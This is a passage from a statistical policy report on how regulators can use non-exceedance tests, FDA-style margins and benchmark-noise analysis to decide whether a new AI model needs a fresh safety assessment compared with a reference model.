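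A rule that imposes duties when a model makes a material jump depends on the "Material jump?" column, and has to specify what happens when the entry is "Unknown". "Unknown" will be a common result with small benchmarks.

### Who has to prove what

If the result is inconclusive, someone has to bear the consequences. The argument for placing them on the developer has four premises:

1. When a test fails to reject its null hypothesis, people go on acting as if that hypothesis were true.
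2. Fewer questions and more random noise make rejection less likely.
3. The developer usually decides how many questions to ask and how much care to take.
4. The developer saves time and money if the verdict is that there is no material jump.

A developer gains from running a weak test if the null hypothesis is "no jump". If the null hypothesis is instead "a material jump", a developer who runs a weak test must still carry out a fuller assessment, and so has a reason to collect good data.

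To show the size of this effect, the table gives the chance that a new model avoids fuller assessment under each of three rules, assuming that the models disagree on individual questions about as often as they did in the example.

| True gain | Questions | Assess only if superiority is shown | Assess only if a material jump is shown | Assess unless non-exceedance is shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 100 | 95% | over 99% | 31% |
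| 0 points | 500 | 95% | over 99% | 82% |
| 8 points | 100 | 42% | 83% | 1% |
| 8 points | 500 | 1% | 54% | under 0.1% |

If the regulator requires assessment only after proof of superiority, a developer whose model is really 8 points better has about a 1% chance of avoiding assessment with a 500-question test and about a 42% chance with 100 questions. If the regulator requires proof of a material jump, that developer's chance of avoiding assessment is above 50% even with 500 questions. Under the non-exceedance rule, it is at most 1% with either test. A smaller test under that rule hurts a developer whose model has not improved at all, because the chance of avoiding assessment is 82% with 500 questions but only 31% with 100.

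Developers already publish statements that rest on the weaker standard. In its system card (safety document) for GPT-5.5, OpenAI reports that the model "does not significantly improve" over GPT-5.4 Thinking on a test of 41 bugs from OpenAI's own research. If each bug were scored as solved or unsolved, a score near 50% would have a 95% margin of error of about 15 percentage points. A test of that size could easily miss an improvement that matters.

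The second premise holds for random noise but not for every kind of poor work. The FDA warns that carelessness, which can make a superiority trial fail, can make a non-inferiority trial succeed, because mistakes such as giving patients the wrong treatment tend to make the two groups look alike. A faulty scoring program can similarly make two AI models look alike. If it marked half of all correct answers as wrong, models with true accuracies of 60% and 68% would score about 30% and 34%, and an 8-point gain would look like a 4-point gain. With enough questions, the developer would pass a non-exceedance test with a 5-point margin.

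Shifting the burden of proof therefore protects against tests that are too small, but not against tests that barely separate strong models from weak ones. A regulator also needs evidence of assay sensitivity, which is a test's ability to detect real differences. The FDA notes that adding a placebo group to a drug trial lets researchers judge whether the trial could have told very different treatments apart, but with a serious illness that is often unethical. AI evaluators can run an old, weak model on the same questions without harming anyone. If the test barely separates that model from the reference model, a small gap between the reference model and the new one is poor evidence that they are alike.

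Developers can object that this arrangement produces too many false alarms. A model that has not changed still fails the 500-question test 18% of the time, so a company that released ten such updates would expect about two unnecessary assessments. A model with a real but immaterial gain of 3 points fails 73% of the time. Under the EU's Code of Practice, a model that loses its status as similarly safe needs independent outside evaluators with expertise in the relevant risk and adequate information security. The Code gives a public call lasting 20 business days as an example of how to find them. Delays of this length could hold back small updates, including ones that make a model safer.

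The developer can avoid most false alarms by using more questions. With 2,000 questions, an unchanged model would pass the test almost every time. A failed test means that the developer has not yet earned an exemption from the ordinary assessment. It doesn't show that the model is dangerous or ban its release. The Code further limits the burden by letting a developer proceed without a qualified evaluator if it searched early and found none, provided it considers the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

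The objection still applies in part to tests with few questions. An evaluator can easily add multiple-choice questions, but experts may need weeks to build a realistic hacking exercise. For tests made of such exercises, a strict non-exceedance rule would in effect mean a full assessment of nearly every new model, which a regulator could require without any comparison.

### Two readings of the European wording

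In Appendix 2.2 of the Code of Practice, the requirement that scores be no higher "within a negligible margin of error" leaves the burden of proof unsettled. Let d be the observed lead and SE its standard error. One reading lets the new model pass if its lead is smaller than the measurement error:

d ≤ 1.96 × SE

The other lets it pass only if the upper confidence limit is below a margin that the developer has fixed in advance:

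d + 1.645 × SE < M

The first formula is close to a superiority test that the new model must fail, and the second is the non-exceedance test. The invented cases below use a margin of 5 points.

| Questions | Observed lead | 95% margin of error | Upper end of 90% interval | Lead smaller than the error? | Upper limit below the margin? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 8.5 | 15.2 | Pass | Fail |
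| 500 | 3 | 3.8 | 6.2 | Pass | Fail |
| 5,000 | 2 | 1.2 | 3.0 | Fail | Pass |

With 100 questions, a developer could use the first formula to obtain an exemption for a model that scored 8 points higher and might really be 15 points better. The same formula would deny an exemption, with 5,000 questions, to a model that is almost certainly no more than 3 points better. A developer would therefore benefit from measuring imprecisely, which is the fault Schuirmann found in the power approach.

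The first reading might still work if "negligible" means that the measurement error must be tiny. A developer with a margin of error of 8.5 points could then not use the provision. Developers would no longer benefit from running small tests, but the rule would be very strict, because a precise test would detect even trivial gains.

Two other sentences in the appendix favour the second reading. One lets signatories disregard "minor increases" that do not materially raise the risk, which allows a margin above zero. The other requires them to account for measurement errors by "incorporating a sufficiently wide safety margin". A safety margin should make an exemption harder to get when the data are poor. The term 1.645 × SE does this in the second formula, but in the first a larger standard error makes the exemption easier to get. However, the drafters wrote neither formula, and a developer who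 used the first could cite the words "within a negligible margin of error" to defend it.

### What the errors cost

The 5% level is a convention, and a regulator could choose a different level by comparing the harm each of the two mistakes would do. This comparison requires the probability that the gain is material, which a p-value does not provide. Bayesian statistics calculates that probability by combining the data with a prior, which describes how plausible each value of D was before the test.

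The simplest choice is a flat prior, which treats all values of D as equally plausible beforehand. In the 500-question example, it leads to these probabilities:

- a gain above 5 points: 15%
- a difference between −5 and 5 points: 85%
- a loss of more than 5 points: about 0.002%

Bayesian statisticians call the interval from −5 to 5 points a region of practical equivalence, meaning the differences they would treat as zero for practical purposes. The psychologist John Kruschke popularised a decision rule based on it. If the range holding the most plausible 95% of values lies wholly inside the region, the analyst accepts practical equivalence. If it lies wholly outside, the analyst rejects equivalence, and otherwise makes no decision. Here the 95% range runs from −0.8 to 6.8 points, which is only partly inside the region, so the rule gives no decision.

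A regulator still has to decide, and can do so by comparing expected costs. Suppose an unnecessary assessment costs one unit and a missed material jump costs 20. If the probability of a material jump is P, relying on the old assessment has an expected cost of 20 × P, and ordering a new one has an expected cost of 1 × (1 − P). The new assessment is the cheaper choice when

P > 1 / (1 + 20) = 4.8%

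At 15%, the example is well above this threshold. Relying on the old assessment would lead to an average loss of 3.0 units, against 0.85 for a new one. A new assessment is the better choice whenever a missed jump causes more than about 5.6 times the loss of a false alarm, so the regulator does not need to know the exact ratio.

With a flat prior, the 15% probability equals the p-value of the non-exceedance test. This match is specific to this simple case, but it shows what a conventional significance level implies. A regulator who uses a non-exceedance test at the 5% level is acting as if a missed jump were 19 times as bad as a false alarm. At the 2.5% level that the FDA normally uses, the ratio is 39.

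The calculation is crude because it counts missing a gain of 5.1 points as a full loss and missing a gain of 4.9 points as no loss, while real harm would probably rise more gradually. It also assumes that a new assessment would catch the problem. If assessments catch only half of the dangerous cases, ordering one prevents only half of the loss, and the threshold for ordering one rises from about 5% to about 9%.

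The result also depends on the prior. Suppose the new model is a minor update, and experience with such updates suggests gains centred on zero with a standard deviation of 3 points. The probability of a gain above 5 points then falls to about 4%, just under the threshold. If the model is a major release and earlier major releases gained 5 points on average, with the same spread, the probability rises to about 19%. Evidence that the developer changed little could therefore help spare routine updates from needless assessments. But developers could also dispute the choice of prior, so a regulator who accepts Bayesian calculations would have to settle it, like the margin, before anyone sees the scores.

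### GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview

A comparison from spring 2026 shows how these distinctions can be overlooked. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured how well OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview carry out expert-level hacking tasks. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4% of the time and Mythos Preview 68.6%. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the gap is within the margin of error. The word "matches" in that headline suggests the models are equivalent, but a gap within the margin of error is not enough evidence to show that.

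The margin of error was large. OpenAI's system card reports that in AISI's pre-release tests, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 66.7% of attempts, plus or minus 15.9 points, and solved 90.5% of the tasks at least once in five attempts, plus or minus 12.9 points. The last two figures match a 95% interval for 19 successes out of 21 tasks. If each of 21 tasks was attempted five times, 71.4% and 68.6% would correspond to 75 and 72 successes out of 105, so the lead may be a difference of three attempts.

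The standard error of GPT-5.5's score was therefore about 8 points. If the standard error of the difference was similar, as Wang's rule of thumb for models tested on the same tasks suggests, the 90% interval for GPT-5.5's lead runs from about −10 to 16 points. With a margin of 5 points, GPT-5.5 could be materially better than Mythos Preview, materially worse, or about the same. Even if the two models had tied, a gain of up to 13 points would still have been possible. Under the first reading of the EU wording, by contrast, a new model could have scored 15 points higher on this test and still have passed.

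AISI's publications give further reason not to rely on the order of the two models. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* had reported a score of 73% for Mythos Preview on expert-level tasks, also averaged over five runs. Mythos Preview's two published scores differ by more than the reported gap between the models. GPT-5.5 ranked second by average success in the system card but first in the later comparison.

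The test could detect large differences. GPT-5.4 scored 52.4%, which is 19 points and more than two standard errors below GPT-5.5. An evaluator could reasonably conclude from these results that GPT-5.5 is better than GPT-5.4 at such tasks, but not that GPT-5.5 is no better than Mythos Preview.

Other evidence also placed the two models close together. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in 2 of 10 attempts and Mythos Preview in 3 of 10, and that no model before Mythos had completed it. These results support the view that both models had passed a milestone that earlier models had not reached, but ten attempts each provide very little evidence about which was ahead.

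A few weeks later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported a gap. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed the same simulation in 6 of 10 attempts, against 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5. It also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system that no model had completed before. Because Anthropic had changed the model in the meantime, these results don't prove that the earlier versions differed. In the same paper, both models succeeded almost every time on the longest of AISI's narrower hacking tasks, even with a tight limit on how much text they could process. AISI concluded that some of the latest models were at the limit of what those tasks could measure. On those tasks alone, the two models would have looked nearly identical, however much they really differed.

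## Choosing how large a difference counts as material

The new model in the 500-question example fails the non-exceedance test with a margin of 5 points and passes it with a margin of 7, on the same data. Drug regulators expect a company to justify its margin, and they have a standard method for justifying it.

### M1 and M2

The FDA bases two margins on the existing drug's effect. M1 is that drug's whole effect compared with a placebo, estimated from past trials, so a new drug that falls short of the existing drug by M1 may do nothing. M2 is the largest loss of that effect that would be clinically acceptable. M2 is a clinical judgement and can never exceed M1.

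Companies estimate M1 conservatively. They pool the relevant placebo-controlled trials and usually take the end of the 95% confidence interval closest to no effect. In the pooled trials of streptokinase, the older drug in the reteplase trial, the death rate was 2.6 percentage points lower than with a placebo. The interval's lower end was 2.1 points, so M1 was 2.1. The clinical judgement was that a new drug should not lose more than half of this benefit, which gives the 1.05 points the company had to rule out.

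Trials of heart drugs usually aim to preserve half of the effect, partly because preserving more would require impractically large trials. Antibiotics have larger effects, and their margins are commonly 10 to 15 points. Drug companies objected that the FDA's 2010 draft guidance had defined M2 "vaguely" and "subjectively", but according to Citeline's *Final Guidance On Non-Inferiority Studies Lacks Industry-Sought Changes*, the final version contained no new definition. The European Medicines Agency says that preserving a certain fraction of the effect is not enough to justify a margin clinically. Losing half of a very large effect could still be unacceptable.

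One of the FDA's examples, the SPORTIF V trial, shows the whole calculation. The trial compared a new blood thinner, ximelagatran, with warfarin in people whose irregular heartbeat put them at risk of a stroke.

1. Six earlier trials had compared warfarin with a placebo. Pooled, they put the rate of strokes and similar events on warfarin at 0.361 times the rate on placebo, with a 95% interval from 0.248 to 0.527.
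2. The cautious end, 0.527, means that going without warfarin multiplies the risk by at least 1 / 0.527 = 1.90. This is M1.
3. Preserving half of the effect, on a logarithmic scale because these are ratios, gives an M2 of √1.90 = 1.38.
4. In the new trial, the event rate on ximelagatran was 1.39 times the rate on warfarin, with a 95% interval from 0.91 to 2.12.

The upper end of the interval, 2.12, is above both margins, so the trial did not even show that ximelagatran was better than no treatment. An ordinary test would have found "no significant difference" between the drugs, because the interval includes 1.

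### Fixed margin or synthesis

SPORTIF V used the fixed-margin method, which turns the old trials into a single number before the new trial begins. The synthesis method sets only the share of the effect to preserve, then combines the old and new data in one calculation. If SE₁ is the standard error from the old trials (scaled by the share of the effect that may be lost) and SE₂ the one from the new trial, the methods in effect use these standard errors:

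- fixed margin: SE₁ + SE₂
- synthesis: √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

The first is always larger, so the fixed-margin method is harder to pass. For ximelagatran to pass, the test statistic had to be below −1.96. It was −0.62 with the fixed-margin method and −0.79 with the synthesis method, so the drug failed both tests.

EFSPI, a European federation of statisticians in the drug industry, objected to the emphasis on M1 in the FDA's draft, calling it "simply a nuisance parameter". EFSPI argued that the question is whether the new drug works, and that the synthesis method can test that without a separate M1. The FDA still recommends the fixed margin, especially for ruling out the loss of M1. It argues that people can understand and debate a single number, and that the fixed-margin method's larger standard error allows for small differences between the old trials and the new one.

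Both methods assume that the existing drug works as well in the new trial as it did in the old ones, which is called the constancy assumption. In the six warfarin trials, which dated from 1989 to 1993, the share of patients with a history of high blood pressure ranged from 32% to 55%, compared with 81% in SPORTIF V. Medical progress can also make this assumption false. Deaths among untreated heart-attack patients fell over time, so streptokinase could no longer be expected to save 2.1 patients in every hundred. The FDA switched to ratios for later drugs of this type because the proportional benefit seemed more stable.

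Sometimes the evidence doesn't justify any margin. Six large trials tested whether aspirin prevents deaths after a heart attack, and in the largest, slightly more patients died with aspirin than without it. The confidence interval for the pooled results included zero effect, so the FDA concluded that aspirin could not serve as the comparison drug in a trial measuring deaths.

### What AI evaluations lack

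AI evaluators have no equivalent of medicine's placebo trials. A heart trial counts deaths, the harm doctors want to prevent, and the placebo group shows how many people die without the drug. A benchmark counts correct answers, and researchers have rarely measured how much harm becomes possible as that count rises. Running an old, weak model on the same questions shows whether the benchmark can separate models (its assay sensitivity), but not how dangerous an extra 5 points would be.

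The closest equivalent would be an experiment in which some people attempt a dangerous task with the model's help and others attempt it without. Such experiments are slow, and newer models can come out before they finish, as happened with Anthropic's laboratory trial.

A margin for AI also needs its own constancy assumption, that a given score corresponds to the same level of risk for the new model as for the reference model. This assumption fails if the new model's training data included the test questions, or if the new model can use tools that make the same knowledge more dangerous.

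### Four possible anchors

Without M1, a regulator has to base the margin on something else. The simplest option is the noise floor, the smallest difference the test can detect. Brom chose a 2-point margin on this basis. With 2,000 questions and accuracy near 95%, each score has a 95% margin of error of about one point, and he considered 2 points the smallest margin a paired comparison could support. The noise floor is easy to calculate, and using it prevents a regulator from setting a margin so small that even an unchanged model would usually fail the test.

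But it measures the quality of the test, not risk. In the 500-question example, an unchanged model has an 80% chance of passing the non-exceedance test if the margin is about 4.8 points. For the same chance, the margin would have to be about 10.8 points with 100 questions and about 1.5 with 5,000. A developer could therefore widen the margin by asking fewer questions. The European Medicines Agency considers it bad practice to choose an arbitrary margin just so that a trial of feasible size can meet it. A company in that position should instead acknowledge that it can't show what it set out to show. Brom himself advises a smaller margin where wrong actions would have serious consequences.

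A regulator could also base the margin on ordinary progress, for example a quarter of what leading models gain in a year. If scores on a benchmark had been rising by 20 points a year, the margin would be 5 points. Anyone with the published scores could check this margin, and it would pick out models that jump ahead of the trend, which earlier assessments are least likely to have anticipated. However, nothing shows that three months of progress is harmless. If progress doubled, the margin would double too, just when old assessments were going out of date fastest. The trend also differs from one benchmark to another, since equal gains in points do not represent equal gains in ability.

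The risk anchor uses the distance to the level at which the argument for the model's safety fails. In an invented example, a reference model scores 60% on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, and assessors consider it safe because it makes too many mistakes to guide a novice. They judge that this argument would fail at a score of about 80%, but they are unsure and give an interval of 72% to 88%. The calculation then follows the FDA's method:

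1. The best estimate of the distance is 80 − 60 = 20 points.
2. The cautious end of the interval gives M1 = 72 − 60 = 12 points.
3. The regulator lets a new model use up half of that distance, so the margin is 12 / 2 = 6 points.

If this test consisted of the 500 questions used throughout this report, the new model would narrowly fail, because the upper end of its 90% interval is 6.2 points. It would pass if its lead were below about 2.8 points.

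The same model would have passed under the synthesis method. If 72 to 88 is a 95% interval, the limit, half of the 20-point distance, is 10 points with a standard error of about 2.0. The new model's 3-point lead is 7 points below that limit, or 7 / √(1.94² + 2.04²) = 2.5 standard errors, and a test at the 5% level requires only 1.645. The fixed margin is safer here because the interval records the assessors' opinions, and the synthesis method would treat them like measurements from repeated trials.

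Of the four anchors, only this one refers to a dangerous level, and its margin narrows as models approach that level. With a reference score of 70%, M1 would be 2 points and the margin 1 point, far too small for a 500-question test. At 72% or more, there would be no margin, as with aspirin, and every new model would need a full assessment.

The weakness of this method is that its inputs are uncertain. The reference score is an estimate, with a 95% interval of about 56% to 64%. If the true value were 64%, the margin would be 4 points. The choice of half is a convention borrowed from heart drug trials. Assessors may also be unable to name a score at which the argument fails. Anthropic had a similar difficulty with its biology tests.

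Experts have to supply the 72-to-88 interval. A regulator could instead ask them for the smallest gain that would matter. The European Medicines Agency recommends consulting specialists or patients' representatives, especially where clinical evidence is sparse. It also expects companies to discuss earlier trials in which people judged a difference of a particular size to be irrelevant. The agency expects an irrelevant difference to be smaller than the smallest important one, so the experts' answer would be an upper limit for the margin.

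Experts can consider facts that scores don't capture, such as the step at which amateurs usually fail when they attempt an attack. But few virologists have seen what a 5-point gain on a benchmark leads to, in the way that a heart specialist has seen patients recover and die. Virologists could probably give better answers about tasks than about points. A regulator could show them the tasks that the reference model fails and ask which ones would change their view of the risk if a new model solved them. The experts should answer separately, before anyone has the new scores, and they should not all work for the developer.

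The risk anchor is the best basis for setting the margin, with outside experts supplying the level at which the safety argument fails. The noise floor then determines how many questions the test needs to support that margin. Ordinary progress is the weakest of the four anchors because a margin based on it would change with the speed of the industry even if the danger stayed the same.

### When the size of the gain misleads

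Even a well-chosen margin on a test score can miss an increase in risk. In another invented example, a 500-question test covers the harmful ten-step project described earlier, but only 5 questions are about the last step. The project fails if any step fails.

| Change in the new model | Gain in test score | Chance of completing the project |
|---|---|---|
| Last step rises from 0% to 95%, the other nine stay at 95% | About 1 point | From 0% to 60% |
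| Nine steps rise from 70% to 95%, the last stays at 0% | About 25 points | Stays at 0% |

With a 6-point margin, the first model would be exempt from a new assessment even though it can now usually complete the project, and the second would need one even though it still can't.

No margin on an average score can solve this, because the project depends on its weakest step, which the average hides. An evaluator can score each critical step separately, with its own margin, but 5 questions are far too few to show that a model has not improved at a step. Testing whole projects, as AISI does with its simulated network attacks, measures the risk more directly but yields few results per model.

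A margin is also irrelevant if the reference model was safe for reasons other than inability. If its safety depended on filters that block dangerous requests, a new model with the same score and weaker filters would be more dangerous. A score within the margin can therefore be taken to mean "no material increase in risk" only if the safety argument is that the model can't do what the test measures, and the test covers every step that matters. The EU's Code of Practice is right to require more than similar scores.

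### Margins in recent machine-learning papers

Some researchers now fix a margin before they run their experiments. *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (2026) tests whether a model remains as accurate when another model challenges it, and sets the largest acceptable loss at 5 points. The interval for the change in accuracy was −1.5 to 6.1 points for a model using the paper's method, Self-Disagreement, which passed, and −28.8 to −13.5 for the base model, which failed. According to the paper, a margin chosen afterwards "would decide its own outcome". *Language-Conditioned Token and Reasoning Efficiency in Large Language Models* (2026), a study protocol, registers a 2-point margin. Its researchers will make an unqualified claim of greater efficiency only if they rule out a 2-point loss of accuracy.

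A margin can be fixed early and still be a poor choice. To put its margin in context, *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026) compares its procedure with clinical trials, including CAP-IT, which tested antibiotic treatment for children with pneumonia. CAP-IT used a margin of 8 points and found a difference of 0.1, with a 90% interval from −3.8 to 3.9. The comparison shows that the statistical procedure is familiar, but the doctors' reasons for accepting 8 points concerned pneumonia and can't justify a margin for an AI system.

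Other researchers tie the margin to a known effect. Patodiya (2026), in *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task*, compared compressed versions of coding models on 542 programming tasks, using a margin of 3 points. Moving from a 3-billion-parameter model to a 7-billion-parameter one with the same type of compression gains at least 5.2 points, so the margin is smaller than a step developers already understand. But Patodiya states that the margin was "chosen after seeing the data", and reports that the verdicts stay the same for any margin from 2.6 to 3.1 points, a range narrow enough that the exact choice matters.

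*Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (2026) is an intermediate case. Piccolo, De Nicolò and colleagues fixed a 2-point margin when they already knew every system's average score but had not yet run any paired test. They later noticed that 2 points was close to the typical gap between the best and worst of three training runs of the same model. Their main comparison was inconclusive, which at least suggests that they did not choose the margin to pass the test. Even if the observed difference had been zero, they would have needed a margin of about 2.3 to 2.9 points to show equivalence.

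Passing a non-exceedance test is weaker evidence if the margin was chosen after the results, because the test's error rate no longer holds. A test at the 5% level wrongly passes a materially better model at most 5% of the time, provided that the margin does not depend on the scores. In the 500-question example, a developer who saw the upper limit of 6.2 points could declare a margin of 7 and pass. A developer who always set the margin above the upper limit would pass every time, however capable the new model was.

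A sound reason for a 7-point margin is equally sound whenever someone writes it down, but if a developer gives it only after seeing the results, outsiders can't tell whether the developer would have found it persuasive had the results been different. For this reason, the European Medicines Agency "strongly" discourages setting the margin this late. The FDA does not accept a finding of non-inferiority when a trial has failed to show superiority and the company set the margin only after seeing the results. A regulator could avoid this problem by publishing one margin for each test and type of risk, so that developers don't choose their own.

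Researchers who did not set a margin in advance can still report the confidence interval and disclose that they had no margin. *No Detectable Change in Side-Level WER from Prompt-Level Context* (2026), a study of automatic transcription of oral-history recordings, found no detectable benefit from adding context to the prompt. The researchers had planned the interval in advance but had not set a margin, so they label as post hoc their interpretation of the interval as a limit on the effect.

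Piccolo and colleagues also report the smallest margin with which each comparison would have passed. For an equivalence test, this is the distance from zero to the farther end of the 90% interval. For the non-exceedance test in the 500-question example, it is the upper end, 6.2 points. This margin comes directly from the interval, so it is valid even if nobody fixed a margin beforehand, and readers can compare it with the margin they consider right. A regulator who had fixed a margin of 6 points in advance would reject the exemption, and the developer could not then pass by adopting 6.2 as the margin.

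## Noise in benchmark scores and the number of questions needed

A regulator who has set a margin of 5 points still needs a test precise enough to show whether a new model's gain is below that margin. Adding questions makes a test more precise, but it does not reduce some errors.

Most recent work on this problem starts from Miller's 2024 paper. Miller splits the variance of a benchmark score into a part due to the choice of questions and a part due to the model's changing answers:

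variance of the score = (Q + R / K) / n

Here n is the number of questions and K is the number of times the model answers each. Q measures how much the model's chance of success differs between questions, and R measures how much its answers to the same question vary between runs. The formula also works for the difference between two models if Q and R describe the question-by-question difference. Adding questions reduces the noise from both Q and R, while adding runs reduces only the noise from R. Miller gave the formulas with few measurements of Q and R, but researchers have since measured both and found sources of error that the formula leaves out.

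### Questions and repeated runs

On many benchmarks, run-to-run variation adds more noise to scores than the choice of questions does. Wang found that for pairs of models tested on MATH500, a set of 500 math problems, the standard error from the choice of questions was typically less than half that from run-to-run variation.

In the 500-question example, the variance of the difference is 0.189. Suppose that 0.069 of this comes from the questions and 0.120 from the runs. The standard error then falls from 1.9 points with one run per question to 1.4 with four runs and 1.3 with ten. More runs can't bring it below 1.2 points, because a different set of 500 questions would still give a somewhat different result.

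The relative sizes of the variation between runs and the variation between questions depend on the test. NIST compared two groups of tasks on which language models averaged about 83%. The models answered word problems about tables more consistently from run to run than questions about logical fallacies, but their success varied more from one table problem to the next. Repeated runs would therefore improve precision more on the logical fallacy questions.

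Run-to-run noise is also large in tests of agents, which are models that use tools over many steps. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, tested three models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems in real software projects. They combined each model with two agent programs and two randomness settings, and ran every combination ten times. The best and worst runs of the same combination differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points.

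Setting the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero did not remove this variation. In one pair of runs at this setting, the model wrote the same first 93 tokens (words or parts of words) and then phrased its next step slightly differently. In one run it searched a single file and failed, while in the other it searched a whole directory and fixed the bug. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, because doing so changes the model's behaviour and can turn run-to-run variation into variation between questions, which repeated runs can't reduce.

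Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that an evaluator needs about 9 runs per model to detect a 2-point improvement with 80% power, and 36 runs to detect a 1-point improvement. These figures apply only to the 500 tasks in the test, so after 36 runs an evaluator would still be uncertain about the models' accuracy on other tasks.

### Prompts and automated graders

Miller's formula assumes that the evaluator has already chosen a prompt and a way of marking the answers. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) measured how much these choices affect the results. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, average accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across four wordings of the prompt.

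A difference of 1.4 points is small, but more questions won't remove it, because every question uses the same prompt. If S is the variance due to such a shared choice and m is the number of prompts or graders that the evaluator averages over, the formula becomes:

variance of the score = (Q + R / K) / n + S / m

Suppose the choice of prompt typically shifts the difference between two models by 1 point. With 500 questions, the standard error in the running example rises from 1.9 to 2.2 points. With 50,000 questions, an analyst who ignored this variation would report a standard error of 0.2 points when the true figure is 1.0.

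The choice of grader can matter more. Developers often use one language model to grade another's answers when there is no answer key. Messing had three models grade responses to AILuminate, a safety benchmark, and found that differences between graders accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score. Graders' disagreements about particular responses accounted for a further 16.7%. Using three graders and three prompts instead of one of each cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. A design costing 120 times as much reduced it by only another 5%.

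These figures probably overstate the problem for comparisons between models. If a strict grader takes 3 points off both scores, the difference is unchanged. The error matters when a prompt or grader suits one model better than the other, for example if the grader gives longer answers higher marks. AILuminate also measures whether responses are safe, which is more open to interpretation than whether a program works. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to use the same grader for every model they compare and to check its marks against human judgements on a representative sample.

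### Computers, time limits and faulty tasks

An agent's score also depends on the computer it works on. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* ran the same Claude model with different amounts of memory and processing power on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work. The model scored 6 points higher with no resource limits than with strict ones. Extra resources, up to about three times the recommended amount, mainly prevented crashes and made no clear difference to the score. Beyond that, they let the model use methods that had previously run out of memory. On 227 SWE-bench problems, raising the memory fivefold added 1.5 points.

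Anthropic advises scepticism about leads of less than 3 points on public leaderboards unless the models ran under matching conditions. Matching the conditions removes accidental differences, but the shared conditions can still favour some models. On one task, some models began by installing a large collection of software and ran out of memory, while others wrote what they needed from scratch. A tight memory limit could therefore hide an improvement in a model that starts by installing software.

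Time limits have a similar effect. Version 4.0 of Terminal-Bench gives every task an eight-hour limit so that the leading models rarely run out of time. Technical problems can also shorten a test. Epoch AI, a research group, notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems when it evaluated its o3 and o4-mini models. If a model could solve 300 of the 500 and the missing 23 were all among those it couldn't solve, its score would rise from 60% to 62.9%. An evaluator should compare two models only on the tasks both attempted.

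Some benchmark tasks are faulty. Buchanan, Linderman and Re, in *Benchmarks as Software*, found defects in 28 of Terminal-Bench 2.0's 89 tasks, including misleading instructions and inadequate answer checks. After they corrected these defects, scores rose by up to 12 points across 19 agents. Several tasks that no agent had solved turned out to be solvable, according to the Terminal-Bench release notes (2026).

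The agents' ranking hardly changed between the old and corrected versions of Terminal-Bench. This is reassuring for a leaderboard, but less so for a rule that requires a new model to beat a reference model by a set margin. If a developer tested the reference model on the old version and the new model on the corrected one, an unchanged model could appear to gain 12 points. Terminal-Bench now uses version numbers that show whether users must rerun the models, only regrade the old answers, or do neither.

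Evaluators can look for hidden errors by testing the reference model twice, on different days or different machines. If the scores differ by much more than the standard error predicts, the standard error calculation has missed a source of variation. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a check that compares two samples from the same model.

### Contamination and saturation

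A benchmark is contaminated if its questions or answers were in a model's training data. The score then partly reflects memorization, and adding questions does not fix this if the same share of them has leaked.

The effect of leaked questions on a comparison depends on which model saw them. In an invented example, a reference model with a true accuracy of 60% saw 50 of the 500 questions during training and answers all of those correctly, so it scores 64%. A new model, whose developer removed the questions from its training data, has a true accuracy of 66% and scores 66%. The true gain is 6 points, but the measured gain is 2. A larger benchmark makes a wrong verdict more likely because it narrows the interval around the measured gain. With 5,000 questions and the same share leaked, the 90% interval would end at about 3 points, and the new model would pass a non-exceedance test with a 5-point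 margin despite its true gain of 6 points.

Contamination of the new model instead makes its gain look too big. This is probably more common, since later models train on more recent data, and a published benchmark has had longer to spread into that data. This error is also less dangerous for the regulator, because it leads to an unnecessary assessment.

Keeping the questions private reduces the risk. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes a programme, announced in July 2026, in which NIST tests models on data their developers can't see. Terminal-Bench 4.0 dropped two tasks because their solutions had become public.

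A benchmark is saturated when the best models get nearly everything right, so it no longer separates them. If the reference model scores 96%, no new model can gain more than 4 points, and any model, however capable, will pass a non-exceedance test with a 5-point margin once there are enough questions. The standard error also shrinks near 100%, so the result looks unusually precise.

A benchmark can be partly saturated even when scores are well below 100%. Suppose an older and a newer model both always answer the same 300 of 500 questions correctly, and on the other 200 the older model scores 40% and the newer one 52%. Their total scores are 76% and 80.8%, a gain of 4.8 points, although the gain on the 200 questions that can still distinguish the models is 12 points.

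An evaluator could remove the easy questions. Terminal-Bench treats a task as saturated when every model in the latest generation solves it in all five attempts, and it removed two such tasks from version 4.0. In a regulatory test, the evaluator would have to remove the questions before seeing the new model's results. The evaluator would then have to set a new margin, because a point on the shorter test represents a different amount of ability.

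### Pairing

Pairing makes a comparison more precise at no cost. When models A and B answer the same questions, the variance of the difference is:

variance of A − B = variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B

The covariance is large when the models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. In the running example, the correlation between their results is 0.60, so pairing reduces the standard error from 3.1 points to 1.9. An evaluator who gave each model a separate set of questions would need about 2.5 times as many questions per model to match the precision of the paired test.

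A paired comparison needs each model's result on every question, but developers often publish only the average. Wang asks leaderboard organisers to release the individual results. A regulator could require developers to keep these results for any model that may later serve as a reference, since they may have withdrawn that model by the time its successor is ready. *evalci* reads such results directly from common testing programs and does the paired calculation.

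### Groups of related questions

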